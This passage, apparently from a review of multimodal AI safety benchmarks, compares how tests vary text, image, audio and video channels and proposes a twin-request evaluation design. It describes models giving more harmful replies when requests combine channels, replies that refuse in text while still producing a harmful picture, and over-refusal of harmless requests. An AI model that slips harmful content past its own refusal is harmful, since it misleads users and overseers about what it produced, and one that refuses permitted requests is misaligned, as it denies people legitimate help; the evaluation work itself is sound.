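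*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of input channels. It converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, using text, images, video, audio and combinations of these, and graded the text replies of 11 models. One of them, VITA-1.5, gave harmful replies to about 5% of single-channel requests but about 37% of those that combined two or more channels.

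To avoid counting misunderstandings as safety, they also asked each model a separate, harmless question about what the input contained. They then calculated the harmful share only among inputs that the model had described correctly:

harmful rate = N(understood and harmful) / N(understood)

This check is more direct than the RedVox judge's, which infers a misunderstanding from the reply. But a model that describes an input correctly in one conversation may misread it in another. The formula can also drop different requests for different models, so two models' rates may not cover the same requests.

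*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested requests in which a picture and a question are each harmless alone but dangerous together. As a control, Gemini rewrote each pair as a single sentence. Twelve of the 13 models with published comparisons handled the sentence more safely than the pair, though the rewriting may have made the danger easier to notice.

CSR-Bench also includes 296 harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best score of the 16 models on the dangerous requests, handling 70.3% safely, but the worst on the harmless ones, answering only 63.1% properly. A test without harmless requests would have ranked it first without revealing this weakness. Liu and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but the correlation between the two published scores is only −0.30, and it becomes positive (0.32) when two versions of Qwen3-VL are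 excluded. Gemini 3 Pro came second on the dangerous requests and first on the harmless ones, so a model does not have to refuse harmless requests to be relatively safe.

For video with sound, *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 input combinations of text, images, audio and video. The table compares these benchmarks with those from earlier sections.

| Benchmark | Input channels that vary | Output judged | Same request put to two output channels | Both channels of one reply recorded |
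|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, *Omni-SafetyBench* | Text, images, video, audio | Text | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, *CSR-Bench* | Text with or without a picture | Text | No | No |
| Savoldi and colleagues, *RedVox* | Text, speech, text with silence or noise | Text | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, *VoxSafeBench* | Text, speech | Text | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, *UniSAFE* | Text, images | Text, images | No, separate requests | Not reported |
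| Peng and colleagues, *Uni-SafeBench* | Text, images | Text, images | No, separate requests | Not reported |
| Xie and colleagues, *TY=>0* | None | Text, images | Yes | Not reported |
| *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* | Text, speech | Speech | No | Not reported |
| Potter and colleagues, *VMDT* | None within a task | Text, video | No, separate requests | Not reported |
| *SafeGen-Bench* | None, always text with a picture | Video | No | Not reported |
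| Jiang and colleagues, *Multi2AV-Safety* | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound | No | Picture and sound, no text |
| Cartagena and Teixeira, *Mind the GAP* | None | Text, tool calls | No | Yes |

Only Xie and colleagues tested the same request on two output channels, and they used just one image model. For speech, *Not the Same Protector* comes closest by comparing typed and spoken conversations, but it changed the input along with the output. Only Cartagena and Teixeira recorded both channels of a reply to compare them, and none of their tools made images or speech.

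An evaluation that saves both the text and the generated media can still miss refusals accompanied by harmful content if it scores the two together. Peng and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if everything after the refusal is safe, so a text refusal with a harmful picture would count as unsafe, with no record of the refusal. Pan and colleagues judge refusal and harm separately for each response, but they report only the total for each, not how many responses were both.

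Speech is the least covered output. *OmniACBench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for models with several input channels examine only text output. It evaluates the speech itself, including whether the delivery suits the context, but it tests skill rather than safety. Similar methods could show whether an assistant's tone is threatening or mocking.

Many safety tests also leave out harmless requests. Neither RedVox nor Peng and colleagues' benchmark measures over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures it for models that take audio input, but a separate benchmark can't show whether the safeguard that blocked a harmful picture would also block a similar harmless one.

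### A small test that would fill the gaps

A tester could fill most of these gaps for one product with, for example, 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. Each request would ask for a short piece of writing, once as ordinary text and once as words inside a picture, with everything else unchanged. Writing suits this comparison best because the same words can appear in both forms. A gory scene has no exact equivalent in text, so it would need a separate test that looks only for replies containing both a refusal and a harmful picture. To test speech, the tester would ask for the same words read aloud.

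The tester would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and layout, such as a threatening letter with a friendly one. Requesting each of the 600 pieces five times in each of the two channels would produce 6,000 replies. The tester would save each complete reply, including the picture, any text before or after it, and any error message from a filter.

The twins would measure over-refusal and also show whether the product can do the task. Suppose it refuses 30% of the harmful picture requests, draws something harmful for 20% and draws something harmless for the other 50%. Suppose also that it refuses none of the harmless twins but draws the requested words legibly only 40% of the time. If the harmful words are equally hard to draw, poor drawing would account for failures on 60% of the 70% it attempted, or 42% of all the harmful requests. Safety training could then explain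 at most 8 of the 50 percentage points of harmless pictures. A separate question asking the product to describe what the user wants, like the one Pan and colleagues used, would help distinguish misunderstanding from poor drawing.

At least two judge models would grade the text and the picture separately and then the whole reply, and people would settle any disagreements. Pan and colleagues used five judges and sent every three-to-two split, 11.6% of the verdicts on harm, to human reviewers. Pictures could need much more human review. Jiang and colleagues' three judges all agreed on only 62% of the generated videos, so experts labelled all 32,592. If judges disagreed that often here, people would have to check about 1,130 of the 3,000 picture replies.

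Jiang and colleagues also found that their judges missed harm that came from sound and picture together. People should therefore check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts too, along with every reply in which the text refuses but the model still produces a picture.

Three hundred harmful requests would be enough to detect frequent mismatches but not to rule out rare ones. If the product refused 80% of the 1,500 harmful picture requests in text, the tester would have 1,200 refusals. If none came with a harmful picture, the conditional mismatch rate would probably be below 0.25%, provided the replies were independent. But if the product always responded identically to the same request, the 1,200 refusals would amount to only 240 separate cases, and that limit would rise to 1.25%. A tester with a larger budget should add new requests before more repeats.
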